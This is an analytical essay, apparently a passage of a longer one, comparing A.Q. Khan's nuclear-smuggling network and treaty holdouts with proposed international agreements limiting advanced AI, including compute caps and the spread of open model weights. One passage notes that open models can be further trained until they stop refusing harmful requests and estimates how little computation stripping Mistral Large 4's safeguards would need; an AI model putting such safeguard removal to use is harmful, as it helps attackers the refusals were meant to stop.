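| North Korea: a hall of 2,000 centrifuges, 2010 | 0 years | It could have designed and built 2,000 simple machines between 1997 and 2010, with a tenth to a quarter of the output | 13 years | It would have needed 26 years to install better machines in large numbers, as Iran did between 1987 and 2013, instead of 13 |
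| Libya: a working enrichment plant, never reached | 0 years | Libya gave up its equipment before any plant ran | 10 years, all lost in 2003 | The network would have finished the plant by about 2008, and Libya alone would have needed at least ten years longer |

If Montgomery is right, the low figure for Iran would be negative, meaning a delay instead of a saving. Using the four extra years that Kemp found for Pakistan's design would make it minus four, but Iran's quick progress after 1997 is evidence against that. The high figure is probably too high, because Iran had more industry than Libya and later redesigned the P-2's rotor itself. A saving of two to five years seems more likely than either end of the range, though no document would prove it.

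For North Korea the range leans the other way. Its engineers were capable of building a centrifuge on their own, but they appear to have started with samples of a machine at least four times as productive. The case that Khan's help raised output is stronger than the case that it saved years. The high figure uses Iran to represent a country without Khan's help, but Iran had some, so North Korea might have taken even longer without any.

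Delaying Iran's programme would have mattered only if someone had used the extra time. At the high estimate, and if everything later had slipped by the same amount, Iran would have run its first full cascade in 2014 instead of 2006. Governments would then have been negotiating over a much smaller programme in 2015. But the delay would not have removed Iran's reasons for wanting enrichment or Israel's for fearing it, so a war over an Iranian programme might still have come later.

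### Whether the treaty would have stopped him

The NPT's defenders can point out that almost every weakness Khan used was inside the treaty system. The designs leaked from Urenco, a consortium of three states that had signed the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials were worried about the German and Dutch centrifuge programmes before Urenco or the NPT existed. Those programmes were then unclassified and completely uncontrolled, and Brazil had already bought several machines.

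Khan's foreign middlemen also operated from countries inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Apart from Pakistan, every country that the IAEA linked to Libya's order was a member. Russell and Boureston (2012), in *Illicit Trafficking Challenges*, also place intermediaries of Khan's in Austria, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, all members too. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear specialist whom they quote, found no sign that these people were acting for any government. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, thought that trade of this kind among developing countries would undermine a system designed to control exports from a few advanced suppliers.

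Had Pakistan joined the NPT, the treaty's text would have restrained it less than one might expect. Miller and Scheinman note that the treaty does not explicitly forbid non-nuclear members from helping other states acquire the bomb, although doing so would violate its purpose. Members must require safeguards on enrichment equipment they export, so the secret sales would have been a breach. But IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material and would not normally have kept a list of retired aluminium rotors. They also missed Iran's own centrifuge work for well over a decade.

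Khan had centrifuges to sell because Pakistan ran a military enrichment plant that no inspector could enter. If Pakistan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its promises, it would have had no weapons plant and no first-generation centrifuges left over when a second generation replaced them. The exemptions that let Khan ship goods without a licence were part of a secret weapons programme. Miller and Scheinman call the transfers "arguably" intrinsic to Pakistan's position outside the treaty.

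How much harm came from tolerating Pakistan depends largely on how it would have behaved as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it had complied, the trade would not have happened. But Bhutto and Zia both badly wanted the bomb, so it is more realistic to assume that Pakistan would have joined and cheated, as Iran did. It might then have had a smaller secret plant, fewer spare centrifuges and more to fear from discovery. Staying outside let Pakistan build a large programme without breaking any treaty and, after 2003, keep inspectors away from the laboratory where the centrifuges had come from.

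### The argument from the 1990 cut-off

American aid stopped in October 1990 and did not resume on a large scale until after September 2001. Between those dates, the network supplied Iran with 500 sets of parts and P-2 drawings, Libya with its first complete centrifuges and its uranium gas, and North Korea with probably most of what it received. In the years of tolerance, the network is known to have delivered much less, mainly the drawings and sample parts of 1987 and whatever Pakistan sent in 1989 and 1990.

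A supporter of the aid could conclude that ending it removed the only restraint. In 1990, the year aid stopped, General Beg warned Rowen that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if American support fell short. Washington also withheld F-16s that Pakistan had bought, and from 1992 Pakistan's army looked to North Korea for a missile that could serve some of the same purposes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), Albright believes the transfers to North Korea had some higher-level backing, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. If so, losing influence over the government would have mattered most in the North Korean case.

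The timing of the earlier deals weakens this reading. Khan made his first offer to Libya in January 1984 and sold the drawings to Iran in 1987, when American aid was at its height and a ban on transfers was one of its conditions. He may have sold little in those years because he had little to sell, as his laboratory was only then replacing its P-1s. Renewed aid did not stop him either. Libya received its bomb papers and most of its P-2 parts after the United States had lifted its sanctions.

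Critics of tolerance argue that the damage was done by 1990, because the United States had let Pakistan's nuclear capability mature. They are partly right. When aid ended, Khan already had surplus centrifuges, a better model in production, a Chinese bomb design and a network of experienced suppliers, and ending aid could not take these away.

Most of the harm did not depend on American money. Pakistan had the stolen designs by 1975 and enriched uranium at Kahuta in 1978, three years before the large American aid package of 1981. It also kept its programme through the decade without aid in the 1990s and tested in 1998, which is some evidence that firmness would not have stopped it. A cut-off held from 1979 would have hit a weaker programme and a poorer government, so it might have worked better, though the intelligence agencies thought at the time that it would not.

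Tolerating Pakistan did its clearest damage through the treatment of its suppliers. The people who bought parts for Pakistan in the 1980s, such as Tinner and Lerch, later worked for Khan's export business. Washington pressed other governments to block individual shipments, but it had twice talked the Dutch out of arresting Khan, and it waived the Solarz amendment as soon as it applied it. Prosecutors who treated the buying network as a serious crime would also have been breaking up the future selling network.

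Pakistan's behaviour suggests that evidence mattered more than aid in its decisions to act against Khan. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001, when Pakistan was still under sanctions, and put him under house arrest in 2004, when Pakistan was receiving aid but the Americans had shown Musharraf proof of Khan's sales. In the 1980s the Americans had proof of the weapons work but apparently none of the sales, so they could not confront Zia in the same way.

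### The other holdouts

If staying outside the treaty led naturally to nuclear sales, other holdouts should have behaved like Pakistan. This comparison depends heavily on which states it includes. The table includes China, which had the bomb before the treaty and stayed out until 1992, and North Korea, which has been outside since 2003.

| State | Time outside the treaty | Known or alleged transfers |
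|---|---|---|
| India | Throughout | No known state sale; in 2004 the United States penalised two former heads of its nuclear power company over alleged help to Iran, and later lifted the penalty on one |
| Israel | Throughout | Alleged nuclear dealings with South Africa in the 1970s, including tritium, a gas that boosts bombs, in exchange for uranium |
| South Africa | Until 1991 | No known sale by the state of its own bomb technology; a private engineer there sold equipment to India |
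| Pakistan | Throughout | Centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea; enrichment help to China, by Khan's account |
| China | Until 1992 | A bomb design to Pakistan, and weapons-grade uranium as well, by Khan's account |
| North Korea | Since 2003 | Help with a secret reactor in Syria, according to American officials, which began before it left the treaty |

India, Israel and South Africa are the best evidence that a tolerated holdout can keep its technology mostly to itself. Each government controlled its programme, and none depended on smuggled parts as heavily as Pakistan did. India and Israel also had a strong interest in keeping their neighbours from getting the bomb. The most serious possible exception is Israel's alleged offer of nuclear weapons to South Africa, which Israeli leaders have denied. Analysts also still disagree about whether a flash that a satellite recorded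 over the South Atlantic in 1979 was a nuclear test involving either country.

Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not guarantee that a country's nuclear expertise will stay out of other weapons programs. South African engineers helped build equipment for Libya after South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that states give sensitive nuclear help for balance-of-power reasons and not only for money, according to a summary by IGERT, an American doctoral training programme. His argument fits China, which armed Pakistan, the enemy of its rival India, but it fits Khan's sales to Libya badly, since Pakistan gained no obvious advantage from them.

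Washington did not treat China, India, Israel and Pakistan alike, which makes it hard to compare tolerance with firmness. In a roundtable published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, Jayita Sarkar asked why the Chinese and Indian tests had raised acute fears in Washington that other countries would seek nuclear weapons, while Israel's capability never had. American officials tolerated Israel most easily, but the centrifuge sales came from Pakistan.

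Six cases cannot show much about how often holdouts pass on nuclear technology. Of India, Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, only Pakistan passed on a great deal. If the four were independent draws from all possible holdouts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1 to 81 per cent. Adding China and North Korea makes it three in six, with an interval from about 12 to 88 per cent. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the cases are not independent. Pakistan built its bomb because India had one, and did so partly with China's help. Any claim that holdouts usually leak, or usually do not, therefore rests on an argument about how states behave rather than on this record.

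### What else the United States could have done

The most drastic peaceful alternative was to keep the 1979 aid cut-off in place. The United States would then have been free to enforce its own laws, but the Afghan resistance would have lost its supply route, or at least had a much less secure one, and Kahuta would probably have stayed open. Attacks on Pakistan's plants, which India considered, would have risked a war and left the blueprints untouched.

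Kemp thinks policy should concentrate on Pakistan's motive, which a security guarantee against India would have addressed. But the United States was unwilling to give one, as Shultz had acknowledged. It could still try persuasion alone, but its record of talking countries out of making nuclear fuel is mixed, according to NPEC, a Washington group that studies nuclear policy.

A narrower bargain would have accepted Kahuta and concentrated on stopping nuclear exports from it. Montgomery's 2005 article recommends a similar approach to suppliers like Pakistan, which he calls hubs. It would combine diplomatic, social and economic benefits with credible threats and clear red lines. In the 1980s such a policy could have included an export law covering military laboratories, a count of retired centrifuges and an American intelligence effort aimed at goods leaving Pakistan. Zia would have resisted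 the law and the count, since he had already refused outside verification as an insult to sovereignty. The intelligence effort did not need his consent. Its main drawback would have been diverting analysts from Soviet forces in Afghanistan and Pakistan's own bomb.

Miller and Scheinman proposed similar engagement in 2003, including strict export controls and support for a ban on producing new bomb material, without asking the holdouts to disarm first. The obvious objection is that rewarding good conduct outside the treaty makes staying out more attractive. Governments will accept that drawback when they want a partner, as they did when they exempted India in 2008. The United States had already accepted it with Pakistan in the 1980s and could have asked for more in return.

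Arresting the European suppliers would have meant giving up even less. It would have needed Dutch, German and Swiss cooperation, which was often poor, and the CIA would have lost some of its view into Pakistan's purchases. But it would hardly have threatened the Afghan supply route, since the suppliers were not Pakistani officials. The case for acting in 2000 is stronger because the agencies understood the network far better by then. They would have lost the chance to identify the unknown customer, but they never identified it anyway. Acting then could have kept the bomb papers and the workshop out of Libya and prevented drawings from being copied onto CDs.

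### The three claims after Khan

Few countries have nuclear weapons, and Khan's sales did little to change that. Of his known customers, only North Korea has the bomb, and it built its first one without his help. His sales may still have contributed indirectly to North Korea's arsenal, the world's ninth, because the dispute over its enrichment ended the agreement that had frozen its plutonium reactor. Good management explains the low number less well than Kemp's argument that most countries that could build a bomb have decided not to, often because they value their ties with the United States or fear condemnation. The low number is therefore weak evidence about whether it is safe to tolerate holdouts.

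The survival claim also holds, but the damage was greater than its supporters usually admit. Montgomery sees a pattern in which governments tighten the rules after each serious lapse, and the Security Council's 2004 resolution fits it. But the resolution came after the sales, and it could not recover the drawings or open Kahuta to inspectors. North Korea, the only state ever to leave the treaty, was a customer of Khan's, and so was Iran, which is now debating whether to leave. Both had other reasons for the disputes that led them to that point. Robichaud's narrower point about raising the cost and time of a bomb seems to fit Libya and Iran better than North Korea, since Libya and Iran struggled for years even with a willing seller.

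The claim that tolerating Pakistan did no harm is false. Pakistan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea now has large plants based on it, and Iran had them until 2025. The claim is false even if the low estimate of the years saved is right, because North Korea got a much more productive centrifuge than it would probably have designed quickly by itself.

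American tolerance of Pakistan's nuclear program deserves less of the blame than it might seem to. Pakistan would very probably have built the Kahuta enrichment plant under a harsher policy, and Khan sold his technology under both lenient and harsh policies. The avoidable harm came from failing to arrest suppliers, failing to monitor exports in the 1980s, and continuing to watch the network after 2000 instead of acting against it. Washington could have changed all three while still sending arms through Pakistan to Afghanistan and, later, seeking Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

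## 2023 to 2026: nuclear holdouts in the debate over an AI treaty

No agreement limiting the most capable AI systems is known to be in force, so an AI holdout is still hypothetical. But anyone drafting an agreement has to decide how to treat holdouts, and several writers have looked to the record of India, Israel and Pakistan for guidance.

They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that would be much better than people at every kind of mental work. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In late 2025 tens of thousands signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely.

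### Talks in late 2026

Governments have begun to talk about AI risks without agreeing to limit anything. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither measure includes enforcement or verification or would restrain development in either country.

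The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the American treasury secretary's claim that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if the understanding holds, it covers the use of AI in war, not how powerful the systems may become.

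Other governments are further from a limit. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to found an intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), but it is not known to cap development. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for AI risks, which he wanted ready within a year (UN account in allAfrica, 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*). The summit in Barbados where he spoke did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (in Romanian).

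Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for an AI "pact" at the G20 summit he will host in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, predicts that he will avoid any substantive move when he takes over the G20 presidency in Miami in December 2026. He would need American consent, but Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that Washington planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

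If other countries concluded an agreement now, the most likely holdout would therefore be the United States, the leading developer. The closest nuclear precedent would be France and China, which already had the bomb and stayed out of the NPT for its first 22 years. Writers on AI treaties mostly assume a holdout more like Pakistan, far weaker than the states that made the rules.

Companies also have a holdout problem, because one that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, under which developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that it cited the competitive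 disadvantage of the pause as a reason for common standards.

### A draft treaty that rules out tolerance

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. A draft treaty accompanies it online. Article I commits members not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Wherever unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence, the draft bars states outside the treaty from owning or operating AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI systems, or the means of making them.

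Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop development in non-member states, a duty the NPT does not impose.

The drafters explain the difference in a note on the nuclear record. They credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but say that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it and that North Korea did so after leaving. They consider a single superintelligence built by any non-signatory "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".

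In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It uses almost the same Article I and the same note, so the two drafts represent one school of thought. The United States and China would lead the agreement at first, each with a veto. Its non-proliferation measures would mainly target states outside the agreement, beginning with export controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them. If those failed, members would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and then to other ways of disrupting the work.

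Scher and colleagues also propose incentives for joining, including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as the NPT offers help with civil nuclear technology. They expect US and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every country. They concede that the political will does not exist today, and they consider states outside the agreement and secret projects inside member states the two main threats to it.

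They think even one capable outsider would soon matter. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

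### The limits and how long they would hold

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Scher and colleagues would limit the total computing used in training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). They would also limit how many chips anyone may keep in an unmonitored place, measured against Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
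| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those bans | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Smaller training runs | Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping a cluster of chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

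The ban on new training is strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, or about four and five times the limit. They describe their proposed limits as guesses that need more study, and they set them low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

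The chip limit is meant to make a secret violation very slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In the 16-bit arithmetic that the draft uses to rate chips, they can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Running nonstop at that speed, they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so they would take longer.

The same 16 chips would reach the limit for further training of an older model in about ten weeks and the monitoring threshold in about one week. The chip limit therefore protects the ban on large new models much better than it protects the other two rules.

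Better methods would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop below two after two years, and below one after three, to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

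Their answer is to restrict research as well as training, but a holdout's researchers would not be bound by this. If those researchers found better methods and the methods spread, small unmonitored clusters in member states would become more dangerous, even if the holdout never had enough chips for a large training run.

### What members would do about a refusal

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that many states would refuse a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that leaders who understood the danger would want to sign because they do not want to die either. In their view, people who expect a holdout are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, and that a united group of great powers could deter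 even a leader who disagreed. If deterrence failed, they say, members might have to use force.

They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. That example looks weaker now, because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium and a second war began eight months later. Iran was also a member of the NPT, so the strike did not show what governments would do about a state outside the treaty. The United States sent F-16s to Pakistan, which had not joined the treaty, because it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

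An AI agreement that punished every holdout would need its members to put preventing superintelligence ahead of any war, trade deal or alliance in which the holdout was useful. Governments that fully accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would presumably do so, while those that thought the danger serious but uncertain might start issuing waivers, as Congress did for Pakistan in 1981.

Khan does not appear in Article I of either draft, in the drafters' commentary on it, or in the online answer about states that refuse. The drafters count the states that acquired the bomb outside the NPT but leave out what one of them later sold. Article I addresses development inside non-member states and does not mention their exports.

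The omission is understandable on the drafters' premises, because if the first superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no later sale. Onward transfer would matter earlier, while a holdout still had only methods, chips or less capable models to pass on. Its customers could include treaty members that were cheating, as Iran and Libya were cheating on the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they bought from Khan.

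### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Sceptics of an AI treaty reply that the NPT is a poor model because the same level of success would not be enough. Nine nuclear-armed states is a fair result for a treaty meant to slow the spread of a weapon, but that many exceptions would be disastrous if the aim were to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues agree, and write that such a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The two sides differ over whether anyone could negotiate and enforce a treaty so much stricter than the NPT.

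The sceptics have good reasons to doubt the comparison with the NPT. The treaty let the five recognised powers keep their bombs, so they gave up little by enforcing it. An AI agreement would require the two leading countries to stop their own most valuable work. Each would still want every other country to stop, which is about as much common interest as the nuclear powers had. But the nuclear powers would still have had their own weapons if the treaty had failed.

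Keeping some weapons also makes cheating less rewarding. A country gains little by hiding 100 extra warheads if it and its rival each keep 1,000, but it can dictate terms if both are supposed to have none. Under a ban on superintelligence, every country would be supposed to have none, so a cheat or holdout that built one might gain an enormous advantage, assuming it could control it.

Nuclear weapons also differ from advanced AI in having no commercial use, whereas companies expect to make fortunes from AI and would lobby against a ban. Some sceptics add that the feared black market in stolen Soviet bombs never appeared, apparently because few people wanted to buy one. But Libya paid Khan's network a reported $100 million for the means to make a bomb, so there was demand for production equipment, if not for finished weapons. This strengthens the sceptics' broader argument, because a technology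 that also earned its owner money would presumably find more buyers.

Verification would be harder too. A country can let inspectors into an enrichment plant without showing them much else, but a data centre may hold military files or the secrets of many companies. War on the Rocks lists similar obstacles: AI has many uses, cheating is hard to detect, and governments are reluctant to reveal what their systems can do or to accept limits without knowing what advantages they would give up.

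Its alternative is voluntary confidence-building measures that help rivals avoid an accidental war, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. These also come from the nuclear age, but they do not restrict any capability, so no country can be a holdout in the sense that Pakistan was. Such measures could make an AI crisis between the United States and China less dangerous, but they would leave a third country free to build whatever it liked.

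### Planning for a weaker rival

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a middle position. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement capping the computing power used in training, while some states outside it have "much less but non-negligible" ability to build advanced AI. He thinks it more likely that every state able to host AI development would sign, but he wants terms that would hold if some did not.

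He argues that members should be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead if an outside state that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal.

The figure depends on several assumptions. Finke takes the agreed limit to be about what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for a much larger site, drawing a gigawatt of power, is 12 months, which would allow a longer notice period. Construction could also become quicker, and he assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict a build-up of chips outside the agreement. Members would also have to notice the project when it began. If they noticed two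 months late, the outsider's data centre could be ready two months before they were free to respond.

Four months' notice is one month more than the NPT requires (Finke's appendix mistakenly gives the NPT's period as six months), but less than about 70 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because such clauses have caused disputes in the NPT and other treaties.

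The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan, by Scher and colleagues, would have the members stop a holdout, while Finke's would let them resume development themselves, so a single determined outsider could end the agreement. No NPT member has left in response to India's, Israel's or Pakistan's bomb, but the strongest members had their own bombs and did not need to leave.

Finke's appendix on the NPT mentions the three holdouts and North Korea's withdrawal but not Khan. Finke measures warning time by how long a data centre takes to build, since satellites can watch the construction. Sales like Khan's could shorten that warning. If a state bought better training methods from another holdout, nobody would see the purchase, and the state might need a smaller data centre or fewer months to use it.

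### Delay or prevention

How much a holdout matters depends on what the agreement is for. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States and China without wider enforcement would gain about four times as much time as a pause by the United States alone. An agreement with holdouts is therefore still worth having if the aim is to gain time for safety research. Neither pause would ensure that nobody ever builds a superintelligence too early, though the joint pause would fail later.

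Other risks from AI fall between these two. An agreement to reduce cyberattacks or slow job losses could be useful even with a few states outside it, as the NPT has been. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that none of this matters if the first superintelligence is fatal, and on that assumption they are right.

Onward transfer matters even for an agreement that must prevent a single event, because each recipient is another state that might cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that a holdout has a 5 per cent chance of building a superintelligence over ten years. If it passes its technology to three other states, as Khan did, and each then has the same chance, the risk that at least one of the four succeeds is about 19 per cent. That assumes their chances are independent, which they would not be if all four relied on the same methods and made the same mistakes. The true figure could be lower,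 but any customer with a real chance of its own would raise the risk above 5 per cent.

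## How model weights would spread from an AI holdout

Khan sold machines, and his buyers needed years to get them working, if they ever did. A trained AI model would be far easier to pass on because its weights are a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and the state that handed it over keeps a copy.

An AI holdout's government or companies could publish model weights for anyone to download, or pass them privately to another state. A thief could take them from a developer with poor security. Even without the weights, outsiders could copy some of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers to their questions, a practice known as distillation.

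### Publishing the weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Companies in China, Europe and the United States publish such models. A September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (in Japanese), found that nearly all the largest and most capable open-weight models were Chinese. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models accounted for 4.5 per cent of companies' usage in early 2025 and 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026.

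A company that publishes weights gives away something expensive, so it needs another way to benefit. RedMonk notes that Nvidia's open models help it sell chips, while Alibaba's and Google's bring customers to their cloud services. The Chinese government treats open models as a means to AI leadership by 2030 and supports their developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. A holdout might also want foreign companies to depend on its models, because those companies would then have a reason to oppose sanctions against it.

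These motives weaken as models become more valuable. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to the earlier Kimi K2. Alibaba published a small version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the largest one. RedMonk also found that developers were taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for business reasons and less often because of safety checks. A holdout with the world's best model might prefer to keep its weights private.

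Publishing the weights is the easiest kind of transfer to notice, because the developer announces it. Khan's sales to Iran, by contrast, stayed out of public view for about sixteen years. Members of an AI agreement could test a published model the same day and warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but they would not learn who had downloaded the weights or what those people were doing with them.

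*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, explains that a developer cannot take back access to weights after releasing them. Hugging Face could delete a file, but people who already had it could share it by other means. Mistral, a French developer, released one of its earlier models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also train a model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, then share the altered version. Governments keep some influence over very large models because these usually run in commercial data centres, which are subject to legal orders.

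### How far published models trail the best ones

Published weights are worth more to a buyer or a thief the closer they come to the best closed models, which people can use but not download. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests of ability. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture during assembly.

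Open-weight models appear to lag further behind the best closed models on cyber tasks than they do on average. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind. A later comparison by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

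The newest figures conflict on the trend. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* said in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. On one widely used index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leading closed model 65. Kimi could be only three months behind and still score that much lower if the closed models have just improved sharply.

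All these estimates rely mostly on tests whose questions or format developers know in advance, which may make open models look better than they are. Some comparisons on private tests have found a gap almost twice as wide. The true lag is probably longer than three or four months, but nobody has estimated that it is years long.

### Mistral Large 4 and Libya's order

Mistral Large 4, which Mistral published this autumn, shows how little it takes to move weights. Mistral announced the release of the model's weights, and Stanciuc (2026) reported on 29 October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that they were on Hugging Face. The model has about 1.05 trillion weights, or parameters, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026, in Polish).

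At one byte per weight, the file takes up 1.05 terabytes, and a connection that carries one gigabit a second would send it in about 2.3 hours. To run the model at full speed, a user has to fit all the weights into the chips' memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so this takes at least 14 H100s, which is within the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft limit of 16 outside monitored sites.

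| | Libya's enrichment plant | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Main order placed in 2000, incomplete at the end of 2003 | About 2.3 hours to send |
| Money | Over $100 million, as Laufer reports | Nothing for the file; about $440,000 for 14 H100s at 2025 prices |
| People | Suppliers in thirteen countries, and Libya's own engineers | One person to download it and a few engineers to run it |
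| Border crossings | Shipments from several continents, many of them through Dubai | One data transfer; the chips may have to cross borders too |
| Result | No working plant | A working model |

Compressing a model by storing each weight less precisely reduces these requirements further. Unsloth, a company that makes such compressed versions, measured in its guide *Mistral Large 4* how often each one chose the same next word or part of a word as the original. The chip counts in the table allow for the extra memory that Unsloth recommends.

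| Bits per weight | File size | Time to send at one gigabit a second | H100s needed | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 GB | 2.5 hours | 15 | Not measured |
| 4 | 605 GB | 1.3 hours | 8 | 97.8% |
| 2 | 378 GB | 50 minutes | 5 | 95.6% |
| 1 | 233 GB | 31 minutes | 4 | 90.6% |

The limit of 16 chips would therefore allow two copies of the 4-bit version. Large 4 also uses only about 52 billion of its weights at each step, so it needs less computing than its size suggests. Spider's Web reports that a version of it ran on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, producing about 15 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is fast enough for one person.

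Removing the model's safeguards would probably take little computation as well. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but that figure is for the model as published. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Training Large 4 on another 100 million tokens, far more than researchers have usually needed to remove refusals from a model, would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the threshold for approval under the draft agreement. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* (in German) reports that Mistral concedes the model could make real attacks easier.

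The comparison with Libya is incomplete. France is not an AI holdout, because there is no agreement for it to stay out of. Large 4 is not one of the strongest models either. Lautier's French review, *Mistral Large 4*, ranks it fifth among open-weight models on a general index. Sixteen chips could run only a few copies, so an attacker who needed thousands of copies running at once would need a data centre.

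Libya ordered a plant that could have kept making bomb material, whereas someone who downloads Mistral's Large 4 gets a finished model but not the means to make its successor. By Lautier's account, Mistral trained the model on 3,800 advanced Nvidia chips. In that respect, weights are more like a delivery of enriched uranium than a set of centrifuges, except that the recipient can copy them and doesn't use them up.

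A bigger difference is that a holdout could publish weights lawfully. Khan had to work in secret because his sales broke promises that his customers and Pakistan had made, and because other governments could seize his freight. A state outside an AI agreement would have made no such promise, and a company there could release a model with a press announcement, as Mistral did. Member states could forbid their citizens to download it, but they could not stop the release by seizing a shipment or arresting a supplier.

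### Secret sales and gifts

A holdout might prefer to pass its weights to a single state for money, for something it needs, or to strengthen an ally. North Korea had missiles that Pakistan wanted, and China armed Pakistan against India. No government is publicly known to have secretly given another the weights of a leading AI model, though similar bargains are easy to imagine. At the company level, News.at reports that Mistral gives chosen partners, including the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, access to a specialised version of Large 4.

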